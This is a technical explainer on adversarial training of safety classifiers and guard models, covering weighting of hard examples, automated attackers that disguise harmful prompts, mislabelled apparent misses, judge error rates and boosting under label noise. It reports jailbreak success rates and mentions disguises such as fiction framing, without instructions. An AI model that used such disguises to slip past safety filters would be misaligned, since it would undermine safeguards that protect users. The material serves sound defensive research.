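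A developer could use the same formula for a safety classifier. The usual loss for a classifier is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the prompt's label, so the weight is proportional to *p* raised to the power −1/(λ + κ). If λ + κ is 1, a harmful prompt to which the classifier assigns a 1% probability of being harmful counts 50 times as much as one to which it assigns 50%. The most confident errors therefore get the most weight, including any correct predictions that count as errors only because the label is wrong.

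### What worst-case weighting gained and cost

Zhang's team added WARDEN to existing methods of adversarial training. Two of these, CAT and CAPO, make training prompts harder by altering the model's internal representation of them instead of their words. Unlike CAPO, CAT also trains on ordinary helpful conversations to stop the model from refusing everything. The table shows some of the results. Attack success is an average over four kinds of attack, and λ is either recalculated for each batch or learned gradually during training.

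| Model, method and treatment of λ | Attack success, equal weights | Attack success, WARDEN | Harmless-query score, equal weights | Harmless-query score, WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO, recalculated | 44.12% | 20.63% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT, recalculated | 10.00% | 5.75% | 100% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO, recalculated | 22.62% | 12.13% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, recalculated | 6.25% | 4.50% | 100% | 100% |
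| Llama-3-8B, CAT, learned | 6.25% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO, recalculated | 0% | 0.125% | 85% | 97.5% |

WARDEN lowered attack success in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and in the other two the baseline was already zero. The largest gain was on Mistral-7B, where the baseline was weak. After CAPO training with equal weights, that model answered 67.5% of undisguised harmful requests. WARDEN halved the attack success rate, but the rate was still twice as high as with CAT and equal weights, so the choice of training method mattered more there than the choice of weights.

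Attack success sometimes fell because the model refused more queries of every kind, including harmless ones. When attack success on Llama-3-8B fell to zero, the model's score on harmless queries fell from 100% to 65%. On Zephyr-7B with CAPO, the harmless-query score fell to 47.5% with λ recalculated and 55% with λ learned. These were the only large drops among the 16 comparisons, but a team that measured only attack success would have counted all three as improvements.

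The tests used only 40 harmful prompts and 40 harmless queries, so a single harmless query changes the score by 2.5 points. The drop to 65% means the model failed 14 harmless queries, which is too many to put down to chance. A change in attack success from 6.25% to 4.50% could easily be noise. The team also tuned ε and κ separately for each model and method but did no comparable tuning for the equal-weight baselines.

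Stronger weighting was not always better. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, attack success fell as ε increased to about 0.1 and then rose again. The researchers attribute the rise to training too heavily on a few examples. Holding λ fixed at 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than with equal weights. A developer who tried one arbitrary setting could therefore conclude that weighting is harmful.

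### Training on the classifier's current misses

Developers can also generate new misses throughout training instead of reweighting a fixed set. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a guard model based on Qwen3Guard. For each training prompt, an automated attacker tries a limited number of disguises and stops at the first one that the current guard misclassifies. If none works, training uses the last attempt. The guard then trains on both the disguised prompt and the original, with equal weight, so it keeps seeing prompts it can already classify.

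The researchers compared several versions with the same budget and number of samples. They measured recall, the share of harmful prompts that the guard catches, averaged over nine public test sets:

| Training data | Recall |
|---|---|
| Fixed set, made in advance with 200 disguises | 89.6% |
| New prompts against the current guard, 100 fixed disguises | 90.3% |
| New prompts against the current guard, 200 fixed disguises | 92.5% |
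| New prompts and a growing list of disguises, without feedback from the guard on which disguises to use | 91.7% |
| Full method, with that feedback | 95.0% |

The fairest test of training on current misses compares the two versions that used 200 fixed disguises. Generating prompts against the current guard cut the share of harmful prompts missed from 10.4% to 7.5%. Feedback about which disguises still worked also helped. Without it, the version with the growing list missed 8.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 5.0% for the full method.

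Some of this improvement extended to attack families that the researchers had kept out of training. As the list of disguises grew from 50 to 200, the success rate of those unfamiliar attacks fell from 54% to 26%. It ended at 38% without feedback from the guard, and at 49% when the list stayed at 50 disguises. Testing on unfamiliar attacks comes closer to measuring the remaining jailbreaks than recall on public prompts does. The result is more hopeful than the one for Sangfor's guardrail, although about a quarter of the unfamiliar attacks still got past the final guard. More varied training data may explain the difference, since Sangfor added one threat per round. *Active Attacks* also suggests that variety helps, because after repairs based on its more varied prompts, the other attacker found far fewer jailbreaks.

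The training also had to include disguised harmless prompts. The full method allowed 98.8% of questions in a set about everyday physical tasks and 80.0% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Those figures fell to 81.5% and 59.0% when the harmless prompts were left undisguised, and to 58.2% and 25.0% when training included no harmless prompts. Recall rose in both cases, but the researchers note that this may reflect more cautious filtering rather than better recognition of intent.

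### Hard examples compared with ordinary ones

Collecting misses takes effort that developers could spend on writing ordinary training examples. Checkervarty (2026) compared misses with ordinary examples in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, using probes that detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Only detecting harmful replies is close to the job of a safety classifier.

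The experiment added retraining to a loop much like Blandfort and Graham's. Each probe began with 50 training examples. The loop added the conversations that the probe misclassified to the training set, along with a lightly edited copy of each that had the opposite label, and then trained a new probe on the enlarged set. Four attackers each ran ten rounds.

The results use AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The gains below are for attackers that had a description of the conversations in the final test.

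| What the probe detects | Gain from ten rounds | AUROC after ten rounds | Best ordinary generated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Harmful replies | under 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Training on the probe's errors helped with two of the three tasks, but none of the adversarial sets beat the best ordinary set for its task. For instructions, each adversarial example helped about as much as an ordinary one, since about 250 of them did as well as 170 to 350 ordinary ones. The adversarial examples took more work to produce, because a round needed about 150 attempts for each type of error and yielded only 10 to 60 usable successes.

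The model that wrote the best ordinary sets had a detailed description of the test conversations, which developers may not have in practice. The attackers in the table had the same description, so the comparison is fair. But a developer can't describe an unknown jailbreak in advance, so finding errors may be the only way to learn what to write about.

"Difficulty" in the paper's title means how many examples of a type of conversation a probe needs to learn that type, so the title isn't about whether training on hard prompts works. The study mainly found that the amount of data needed depends on how well examples of one type prepare a probe for the others. For harmful replies, a generated training set with no examples of the tested type still gave 90% of the improvement from the full set. For instructions, it gave 67%. With real conversations, the figures were 76% and 51%.

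Checkervarty also gives a rough formula for the extra data that a mixed training set needs:

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

*K* is the number of kinds, and *T* is the average AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. *R* is the number of mixed examples needed to match one example of the right kind. If training on one kind fully prepares the probe for the rest, *T* and *R* are both 1. If it doesn't help at all, *T* is 0.5 and *R* equals *K*. With four kinds and a *T* of 0.75, as for harmful replies in real conversations, *R* is 2.5, so if 10 examples of one kind were enough for that kind alone, the mixed set would need about 25. The formula came within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 types of real conversation and 8 of 13 types of generated conversation.

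A developer could make the same measurement on attack families before deciding how to use the misses. If a classifier trained on one family also catches the others, more examples of a known miss may be enough. Otherwise each family will need its own examples, and testing effort is better spent finding new families. Sangfor's results suggest that its six threats were closer to needing separate examples.

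Choosing hard examples automatically has had mixed results. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Apple that uses a small classifier to rank training examples by loss. The method discards the 20% with the highest loss as likely mistakes and keeps the remaining examples with above-average loss. A larger model trains on these, then writes 10,000 new examples to train the small classifier.

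The classifier's F1 rose slightly on three test sets but fell from 0.686 to 0.572 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. However, a measure of how well it ranked ToxicChat prompts across all thresholds rose from 0.737 to 0.783. The classifier may therefore have become better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones but needed a new threshold, which might have recovered some of the lost F1. The experiment did not compare training on hard examples with training on randomly chosen ones, so it cannot show whether choosing hard examples caused either change.

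Ilin and colleagues next rewarded the larger model for writing examples on which the classifier had a high loss, which made things worse. After two rounds, F1 on ToxicChat had fallen to 0.470 and the ranking measure to 0.694. When they read the examples, they found that the model had learned to write safe prompts where it should have written unsafe ones, and the reverse. These prompts had the wrong labels, so the classifier's loss was high exactly when it classified them correctly.

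## How many of the prompts a classifier misses are mislabelled?

Wrong labels can easily make up half of a good classifier's apparent misses, and their share grows as the classifier improves. In the most direct count for a guard model, reviewers judged 77% of the apparent misses to be labelling errors, though they applied the developers' own policy. Testers who revisit misses, and developers who train on them, are therefore partly working on prompts that the classifier handled correctly.

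### How wrong labels collect among the misses

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 prompts labelled harmful in the pool are actually harmless, and that the classifier misses 1% of the other 990, or about 10. If it also correctly classifies the 10 mislabelled prompts as harmless, the testers count those as misses too. They record about 20 misses in total, and about half of them are the classifier's mistakes.

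More generally, let *n* be the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong and *m* the share of truly harmful prompts that the classifier misses. The mislabelled prompts make up *n* of the pool and the real misses make up (1 − *n*)*m*, so

mislabelled share of apparent misses = *n* / (*n* + (1 − *n*)*m*)

| Wrong "harmful" labels (*n*) | *m* = 10% | *m* = 1% | *m* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
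| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |

If the developers improve the classifier until it misses only 0.1% of harmful prompts, the real misses in the pool fall from ten to one. The ten wrong labels remain and now make up 91% of the apparent misses, so the apparent misses are a much worse guide to the classifier's weaknesses than they were before the improvement. A spot check of the pool would probably not reveal this, because 99% of the labels are right.

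The formula assumes the classifier passes every mislabelled prompt. It will block some, since a prompt that an annotator wrongly called harmful may contain alarming words that mislead the classifier too. If it blocks three of the ten, mislabelled prompts make up 7 of about 17 apparent misses, or 41%. A classifier trained on the same annotators' labels may also have learned their mistakes, which would lower the share further.

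A more general formula allows for this. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes it as

θ = π*c* / *f*

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled items on which the classifier disagrees with the label, *f* is the share of all items on which it disagrees, and θ is the share of those disagreements in which the label is wrong. Since *c* can't exceed 1, θ can't exceed π/*f*. If a random check finds that 0.5% of the labels are wrong, and 2% of the pool are apparent misses, at most a quarter of those misses are mislabelled.

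### An audit by a guard model's developers

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a small open guard model from Astroware AI and includes an audit of the model's apparent errors. Reviewers examined 1,420 prompts on which the guard disagreed with the labels in an English benchmark. They judged the label wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the guard wrong in 648 (45.6%), and left 41 (2.9%) unresolved.

Nearly all of the wrong labels were on apparent misses. The reviewers ruled that 77% of the apparent misses were labelling errors, compared with 3% of the false alarms. These percentages imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 false alarms, so roughly 215 of the apparent misses were real or unresolved. The developers attribute the labelling errors to annotators' tendency to label borderline prompts as harmful to be safe.

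Correcting the labels lowered the guard's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. If 77% of the original misses came from wrong labels, then at least 7% of the benchmark's "harmful" labels (77% of 9.5%) were wrong by the reviewers' standard.

That standard was HaloGuard's constitution, a written policy divided into 2,940 subcategories. The account of the audit mentions no outside reviewer and no measure of how often reviewers agreed. The developers have an interest in overruling "harmful" labels, because each one they overrule lowers the miss rate they can publish. They had also used the same constitution to generate the guard's training data, so if the constitution wrongly permits something, the guard will probably pass it, and a reviewer who follows the constitution will call that correct.

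Some of the published examples of mislabelling are hard to dispute, such as a request for a joke about men. Others depend on the policy. The reviewers overruled a "harmful" label on a Spanish query about "stalking" Facebook photos because looking at public photos is legal, but another operator could reasonably want to block it. The developers also don't count an insult as harmful if it doesn't ask the model for anything. ToxicChat, one of the test sets they report results on, measures toxic language, so a label that is correct under its policy could be wrong under theirs.

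The corrected miss rate is also hard to reproduce. In one of the audit's two rounds, reviewers checked 74% of the apparent misses. Removing 77% of those would lower a 9.5% miss rate to about 4.3%, so the published 3.1% must depend on reviewers having checked a larger share in the other round or on how the developers averaged their results.

The basic finding is still plausible. If an independent team reversed a third of the rulings on apparent misses, about half of those misses would still be mislabelled. But in one respect the corrected figures are not conservative, although the developers call them that. The audit covered only prompts on which the guard and the label disagreed, so it could not find real misses where the guard passed a harmful prompt labelled "harmless".

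### Harmful prompts labelled harmless

Wrong labels may be common among difficult prompts. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, relabelled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection used to train and test guard models. Six university students read each prompt without seeing its original label, wrote down what the user seemed to want, and decided whether the prompt was harmful. Their verdicts matched the original labels for 72.5% of the prompts. Another 15.2% changed from harmless to harmful, and 12.3% changed from harmful to harmless.

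The 15.2% is a share of the whole set, although the paper's wording suggests it is a share of the prompts originally marked harmless. The three percentages sum to 100, so they must all be shares of the whole set. A breakdown in the paper confirms this, giving the change from harmless to harmful as 18.7% for adversarial prompts, which use some disguise or framing, and 7.0% for the rest. Adversarial prompts made up 70.1% of the set, so the weighted average of the two figures is 15.2%.

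The *n* in the selection formula is a share of the "harmful" labels alone, so it is larger than the 12.3%, which is a share of all the prompts. At least 15.2% of the prompts had "harmless" labels, so at most 84.8% had "harmful" ones, and *n* was at least 14.5% for this set. If half the prompts had "harmful" labels, *n* was about 25%.

Neither figure applies to WildGuardMix as a whole, because Ferrao's team deliberately chose difficult prompts, to which three small classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The students' labels are also uncertain. Where several students labelled the same prompt, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training a classifier on the new labels instead of the originals raised its average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, which is slight evidence that the new labels are better.

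Ferrao's students found more hidden harm than exaggerated harm, whereas HaloGuard's reviewers found almost entirely exaggerated harm. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. HaloGuard's reviewers could find hidden harm only in prompts the guard had flagged, while Ferrao's students also saw prompts that a guard might miss.

*CourtGuard* (2026) reports both kinds of error in public datasets. Its audit found that annotators of one dataset often overlooked violations presented through a professional persona, and that another contained harmless requests marked unsafe because of their topic. This audit, too, comes from the developers of a guard system, who use it to show their system correcting the labels.

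Harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless are a particular problem for methods that concentrate on errors. If the classifier lets such a prompt through, the testers record a correct answer and the prompt loses weight. If the classifier blocks it, they record a false alarm, and retraining makes the classifier more likely to let it through.

### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Guo's results for images suggest that labelling errors become a bigger problem when testers look for prompts that many classifiers miss. Testers might expect the opposite, since one model's quirks would then matter less.

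Guo used ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. People had relabelled all 50,000 validation images twice, and according to the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. One standard classifier disagreed with the original labels on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those images were mislabelled. All 66 classifiers in the main group disagreed with the original label on 1,892 images. Of those that the relabelling could settle, 61% were mislabelled.

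The 1,892 images are 3.8% of the collection, so the general formula gives a *c* of about 21%. All 66 classifiers rejected the label on about a fifth of the mislabelled images, but on less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Each added classifier therefore removes correctly labelled images faster than mislabelled ones. Only 11% of the remaining images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the models could name, which is what someone building a difficult test would want.

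The formula can't predict θ unless *c* is known, so Guo also fitted a curve to the ImageNet results. On this curve, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining images halves. The curve's predictions for two groups of classifiers that Guo left out of the fit were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

The curve was less accurate on new images. ImageNet-V2 is a separate set of 10,000 photographs collected the same way as ImageNet. All 66 classifiers disagreed with the label on 726 of them. Independent human relabelling found that 67% of those were mislabelled, but the curve had predicted 46%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 0.8% wrong labels, the strictest tests left between 13 and 36 images. About half were mislabelled, again more than the curve predicted. Guo suggests that this is because the classifiers rarely misjudge correctly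 labelled CIFAR-10 images, which has the same effect as a small *m* in the selection formula.

The formula is only arithmetic, so it also applies to prompts, but the fitted curve probably doesn't. The curve describes a task with 1,000 possible answers, and a safety classifier has just two. When Guo replayed a published test that allowed only 200 answers, the curve predicted 60.4% wrong labels, but the true figure was 24.1%. To measure the effect for prompts, researchers would have to run many guard models over a pool that people have relabelled.

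One of Guo's experiments involved language, using questions about pictures that were each answered by ten people. An official answer counted as disputed if fewer than half of them gave it. About 19% of all official answers were disputed, compared with 66% for questions that six models all got wrong. These figures measure disagreement between people, so they don't show that the official answers were wrong.

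The examples a classifier misses are not always mislabelled more often than the rest. ImageNet-A is a set of images that classifiers got wrong, from which its creators hand-picked clear pictures of single objects. One annotator found wrong labels on 10% of a sample from it, about the same rate as in ImageNet.

Selecting examples by how wrong the classifiers are, instead of how many are wrong, still picks out many mislabelled ones. Guo ranked the images by the 66 classifiers' average confidence in the official label and took the same number as before from the bottom of the ranking. Of these, 58% were mislabelled, and 77% had also been in the earlier selection. Training methods that give extra weight to high-loss examples, as WARDEN does, could therefore be expected to favour many of the same mislabelled cases.

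### When a judge supplies the label

In a test loop, the judge labels each new variant, so every harmless variant it labels harmful becomes a mislabelled miss. Most published checks of judges cover replies rather than prompts, but they give an idea of how often this could happen.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled replies. One of the two test sets left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. People had labelled 73 of the 330 replies in this set as successful jailbreaks. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of the unsuccessful replies in this set and 5.8% in the other. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, came second. The JailbreakBench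 judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse.

The table shows how many of the replies a judge flagged were harmless according to people. The counts for Mu's study are calculated from its published rates.

| Study | Judge | Replies flagged as harmful | Harmless according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu | JADES | 77 | 10 (13%) |
| Mu | StrongREJECT, with written rubric | 80 | 15 (19%) |
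| Mu | JailbreakBench | 85 | 30 (35%) |
| *SARSteer* (2025) | Prompted language model | 226 | 43 (19%) |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned version | 6,642 | 5,205 (78%) |

*SARSteer* tested a defence for models that take spoken input. Its annotators labelled replies without knowing which model or defence had produced them or how the judge had labelled them. The judge flagged 43 replies that the annotators considered safe and missed only 3 that they considered unsafe, often because it reacted to the topic rather than to what the reply said. A judge with this bias will overlook few real jailbreaks but will add many harmless prompts to the record of misses.

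*A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. According to the paper's text, 78% of these replies were harmful, but its counts show that 78% were harmless. The annotators counted partial compliance and even instructions that wouldn't work as harmful, so a strict definition of harm can't explain the high share of harmless replies.

The two StrongREJECT results come from different versions of the judge, but the replies differed even more. In Mu's set, 22% of the replies were real successes. In the other study, one attack tried a single request up to 10,000 times, and most attempts failed. With that many failures, a judge that mistakenly counts a small percentage of them as successes can produce more false successes than real ones.

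The same thing can happen in a test loop. Suppose 100 variants get past the classifier and the judge is as accurate on prompts as JADES was on Mu's replies. If 20 of the variants are still harmful, the judge will confirm about 18 of them and wrongly confirm about 3 harmless ones. If only 2 are still harmful, it will confirm about 2 real misses and 4 false ones. As the classifier improves, a larger share of the variants it passes will no longer be harmful, so a larger share of the judge's confirmations will be wrong.

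Borderline replies are even harder to judge. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) checked its judges on replies chosen to be difficult. Its researchers agreed with the judge of harmful replies in 91% of cases, but with the judge that looked for refusals of harmless requests in only 79%.

### Wrong labels and disputed ones

Some labels are plainly mistakes, while others are ones that reasonable people would dispute. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give three reasons why annotators disagree about safety:

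- Annotators may misunderstand the task. For example, they may judge a whole exchange when the instructions ask only about the reply.
- The policy may be ambiguous. A ban on offensive language may not say whether a teacher can quote it.
- Annotators may hold different values, so that they disagree about what is harmful even when the policy is clear to them.

Better quality control can fix misunderstandings, but an ambiguous policy needs rewriting, and when people disagree over values, someone has to decide whose values the policy should follow. A majority vote hides the cause of a disagreement because it produces one label in every case. Oesterling and colleagues point out that ambiguity and disagreements over values are hard to separate, since clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

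Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, found examples of each problem when they read through their own guard model's errors. Some "unsafe" labels look like simple mistakes, such as one on a question about how to "wipe out the competition". Others belong to fragments such as "Are you doing well today?", which annotators had marked unsafe because of the surrounding conversation. A classifier that sees only the fragment can't reproduce that judgement. A further group consists of people's accounts of their own injuries or past self-harm, which a children's service might want to flag but a general chatbot might not. The team gives no counts, and like HaloGuard's developers, it has an interest in blaming the labels.

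Disputed labels are probably common. *RSafe* (2025) reports that the 12 annotators of Aegis, a widely used safety dataset, agreed with one another 74% of the time. HaloGuard's reviewers left 2.9% of cases unresolved, which looks low by comparison. A detailed constitution can settle questions that divide annotators, but only for one operator. Some of the 731 "mislabels" in that audit are therefore likely to be disputed labels, and the 77% is better read as the share of apparent misses that HaloGuard's own policy would allow.

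Disputed labels can change the answer a lot. Suppose the 20 apparent misses in the example are 6 clear labelling errors, 6 clear misses and 8 prompts on which policies differ. The mislabelled share could then be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on whose policy the testers apply.

### Odd-looking misses can be real

Zaratiana's team also found real misses, and several of them look odd, so a missed prompt isn't likely to be mislabelled just because it is strange or frivolous. One is a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. Others place a request inside a long piece of fiction, including one about a rogue programmer who discovers a software flaw. The team suspects that the length and detail of such stories dilute the signs of harm. A hurried reviewer could mistake the advertisement request for a joke and the stories for ordinary creative writing.

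Jailbreaks often disguise harmful requests, so a prompt's harmless appearance is weak evidence that it is mislabelled. Ferrao's students, who had to write down what each user wanted before judging the prompt, changed labels from harmless to harmful much more often for adversarial prompts than for others. But some prompts are as harmless as they look. One in their set used a dystopian story about a sharpshooter to ask for video game tips.

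The real misses can also be important, even when they are few. In the example with *m* at 0.1%, ten of the eleven apparent misses are mislabelled, but the eleventh may be the only remaining jailbreak that testers can find with the pool. If they discarded all eleven as noise, they would miss it.

Reading the apparent misses doesn't take long. Ferrao's students needed a median of 57 seconds per prompt, so one person could read 20 in about 20 minutes, and the roughly 930 in HaloGuard's audit in about 15 hours. But the students showed only moderate agreement, so one person's reading won't settle the borderline cases.

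## How can a few hard or mislabelled prompts be kept from taking over?

Testers can cap each prompt's weight and have a person read every prompt that reaches the cap. Without a cap, AdaBoost can end up putting half its weight on mislabelled examples. Some methods go further and abandon errors that persist, which helps when the labels are wrong. But these methods would also abandon real jailbreaks that resist repair, which are the ones testers most need to know about.

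### Why a wrong label keeps gaining weight

AdaBoost's update, including the rescaling that makes the weights sum to one, multiplies the weight of each misclassified prompt by 1/(2*e*), where *e* is the classifier's weighted error. If every classifier in the series has a weighted error of 0.3, this factor is about 1.67 per round.

Suppose an annotator labelled a harmless prompt harmful, and every classifier correctly passes it. In a pool of 1,000 prompts, its weight starts at 0.001 and reaches 0.17 after ten rounds and 0.46 after twelve. The next classifier that passes it will have a weighted error of at least 0.46, even if it is right about the other 999 prompts. To do much better than guessing, a classifier has to block this prompt. A large model can memorise it, but may then block similar harmless prompts too, and if the model can't memorise it, boosting stalls.

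A correctly labelled jailbreak that every classifier misses gains weight at the same rate as a harmless prompt that is mislabelled "harmful". AdaBoost uses only the labels and the classifiers' outputs, and in both cases the label is "harmful" and the output is "harmless".

### Boosting with labels flipped on purpose

*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) measured how much wrong labels hurt AdaBoost. The experiment randomly changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in nine classification tasks and compared AdaBoost with a single decision tree and with bagging. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives every tree an equal vote. The table shows the number of tasks on which AdaBoost was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

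| Labels changed | AdaBoost against one tree (better / worse / neither) | AdaBoost against bagging (better / worse / neither) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 / 0 / 3 | 5 / 0 / 4 |
| 5% | 3 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 5 / 3 |
| 10% | 2 / 3 / 4 | 1 / 6 / 2 |
| 20% | 3 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 3 |

Dietterich warns that the significance test finds differences too readily, but the reversal is too large for that to explain. It is already clear with 5% of labels wrong, a realistic rate for safety data, judging by HaloGuard's audit.

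On one task, 560 of the 2,800 training examples had wrong labels. Their share of AdaBoost's weight rose quickly from 20% and settled at 50%. With the weights at that level, a classifier that always gave the true answer would disagree with exactly those 560 labels, so its weighted error would be one half, the same as random guessing, and its vote would be zero.

Bagging may handle wrong labels better because each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, so many of the trees are trained without a given mislabelled example. Dietterich suggested this explanation but did not test it. However, bagging does not give extra weight to errors, and with clean labels it was worse than AdaBoost on five tasks and better on none.

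### Long and Servedio's four examples

AdaBoost's weights grow exponentially, so several later boosters, including LogitBoost and MadaBoost, use weights that grow more slowly. Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that slower growth is not enough in the worst case.

Their theorem covers boosters that choose votes to minimise a total penalty. Each example's penalty depends on its margin, which is how strongly the vote favours its label. The penalty must fall towards zero as the margin rises, and it must be convex, so it gets no less steep as the margin drops. AdaBoost's penalty, exp(−margin), meets these conditions. For any such booster and any rate of random label flipping between zero and one half, some set of examples exists that the booster could learn perfectly from clean labels but gets half wrong when trained on the flipped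 ones.

The proof needs only two base classifiers, which output numbers between −1 and 1, and four examples whose true label is positive:

| Example | Copies | First classifier's output | Second classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puller | 1 | γ | 5γ |
| Penaliser | 2 | γ | −γ |

The first classifier is right about all four, since its outputs are all positive. Now suppose that γ is 0.05 and that each example appears with the right label nine times out of ten.

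A larger vote for the first classifier would raise the margins of the puller and the penalisers. But it would also make the combined vote disagree more confidently with the label on the flipped copy of the large-margin example, and the penalty for that grows exponentially. A larger vote for the second classifier doesn't affect the large-margin example. It raises the puller's margin five times as much as it lowers each penaliser's, and there are only two penalisers.

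AdaBoost's total penalty is lowest when the votes are about 1.27 and 2.01. Each penaliser then scores 0.05 × (1.27 − 2.01), or about −0.04, so the combined classifier gets both wrong. The penalisers are correctly labelled borderline examples, but the flipped label that contributes most to these errors belongs to an easy example.

Stopping after fewer rounds doesn't avoid the problem, and neither does limiting the total size of the votes in advance. Long and Servedio also ran three boosters on 100 larger data sets with the same pattern and 10% of the labels flipped. The training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. A plain majority vote of the 21 base classifiers would have had a training error of 10%, all from the flipped labels. MadaBoost already caps each example's weight, so a cap alone can't guarantee good results on data like these.

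### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is a worst-case result. Its examples depend on the booster and the noise rate, so it doesn't show that a typical prompt pool would cause such a failure. It also assumes that labels are flipped at random, whereas annotators' mistakes often follow a pattern, such as labelling borderline prompts as harmful out of caution.

Some boosters that fall outside its conditions can provably tolerate random label flips. They build a branching program, where each classifier's output determines which classifier gets the example next. Because this splits the data into separate groups, Long and Servedio expect these boosters to work best with plentiful training data, but there are rarely many missed jailbreaks to train on.

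Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the failure comes from combining the base classifiers in a single weighted sum, not from the convex penalty or from boosting. They built a booster that also minimises a convex penalty but can produce other kinds of model, such as decision trees. On Long and Servedio's examples, it finds the best possible classifier at any noise level when it builds trees, but fails when it builds weighted sums.

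This answers the theorem well but helps less with a prompt pool. A tree can put each distinct example in its own group and predict the majority of that example's labels, nine-tenths of which are right. In a typical pool, each prompt appears once with one label, so no majority can correct a mistake, and a flexible model could learn the wrong label. Mansour and colleagues also assume that training covers every possible input, and they don't address how well their booster would do on new ones.

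The negative result also extends to penalties that treat misses and false alarms differently. With enough noise and a lopsided enough penalty, the weighted sum can do worse than a coin toss. Penalising misses more heavily than false alarms, as Sangfor does, therefore can't be relied on to protect against wrong labels.

### How many prompts the weights are worth

A developer can measure how much a few prompts dominate the pool by calculating the effective sample size. If the weights sum to one, this is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is the number of equally weighted prompts that the weighted pool is equivalent to, so when all 1,000 prompts have equal weight, it is 1,000.

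After one AdaBoost update, each of the 20 misses in the example pool has a weight of 0.025, and the other 980 prompts share the remaining half. The squared weights add up to

20 × 0.025² + 980 × (0.5/980)² ≈ 0.0128,

so the effective sample size is about 78. If developers then drew 1,000 training prompts according to these weights, they would expect about 25 copies of each miss. One wrong label among the misses would change the weighted error by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 under equal weights.

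Capping each weight at 0.01 cuts the 20 misses' share of the effort from 50% to 20%. The difference goes to the other prompts, and the effective sample size rises to about 377.

| Weights | Share on the 20 misses | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2% | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| AdaBoost, one update | 50% | 0.025 | 78 |
| AdaBoost, one update, capped at 0.01 | 20% | 0.01 | 377 |
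| AdaBoost, two updates | 58% | 0.071 | 35 |

The last row uses the second classifier from the earlier example, which still missed five of the 20. The effective sample size falls faster and faster if the same prompts keep failing. When one prompt has a weight of 0.46, the effective sample size of the whole pool is below five. Capping each prompt's weight at 0.01 prevents this, because at least 100 prompts must then share the weight, and the effective sample size can't fall below 100.

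### What a cap costs

*Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) explains how a cap on each example's weight limits the influence of wrong labels. Suppose a training method can cope with 10% wrong labels, and 1% of the labels are wrong. If boosting raises some weights to 20 times the equal share, the wrong labels could make up 20% of the weighted data, which is more than the method can cope with. A cap of ten times the equal share keeps them to at most 10%. This holds even for the worst possible wrong labels, because the limit depends only on the cap and how many labels are wrong.

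Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, applies the cap in its update rule. Every prompt starts with a score of 1, which falls as the classifiers do well on that prompt and never rises above 1. The algorithm can therefore emphasise a missed prompt only by reducing the weight of others. For a pool of *m* prompts, no weight exceeds 1/(κ*m*), where κ is the share of the pool that the final vote may get wrong.

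κ sets both the cap and the permitted error, so lowering the cap weakens the guarantee. A cap of 0.01 in a pool of 1,000 means that κ is 0.1, so the vote could still get nearly 100 prompts wrong, while the classifier in the example missed only 20 to begin with. To guarantee fewer than 20 errors, κ would have to be 0.02, which raises the cap to 0.05. Twenty prompts could then hold all the weight, and the cap would not limit AdaBoost's first update, which gives each missed prompt a weight of 0.025.

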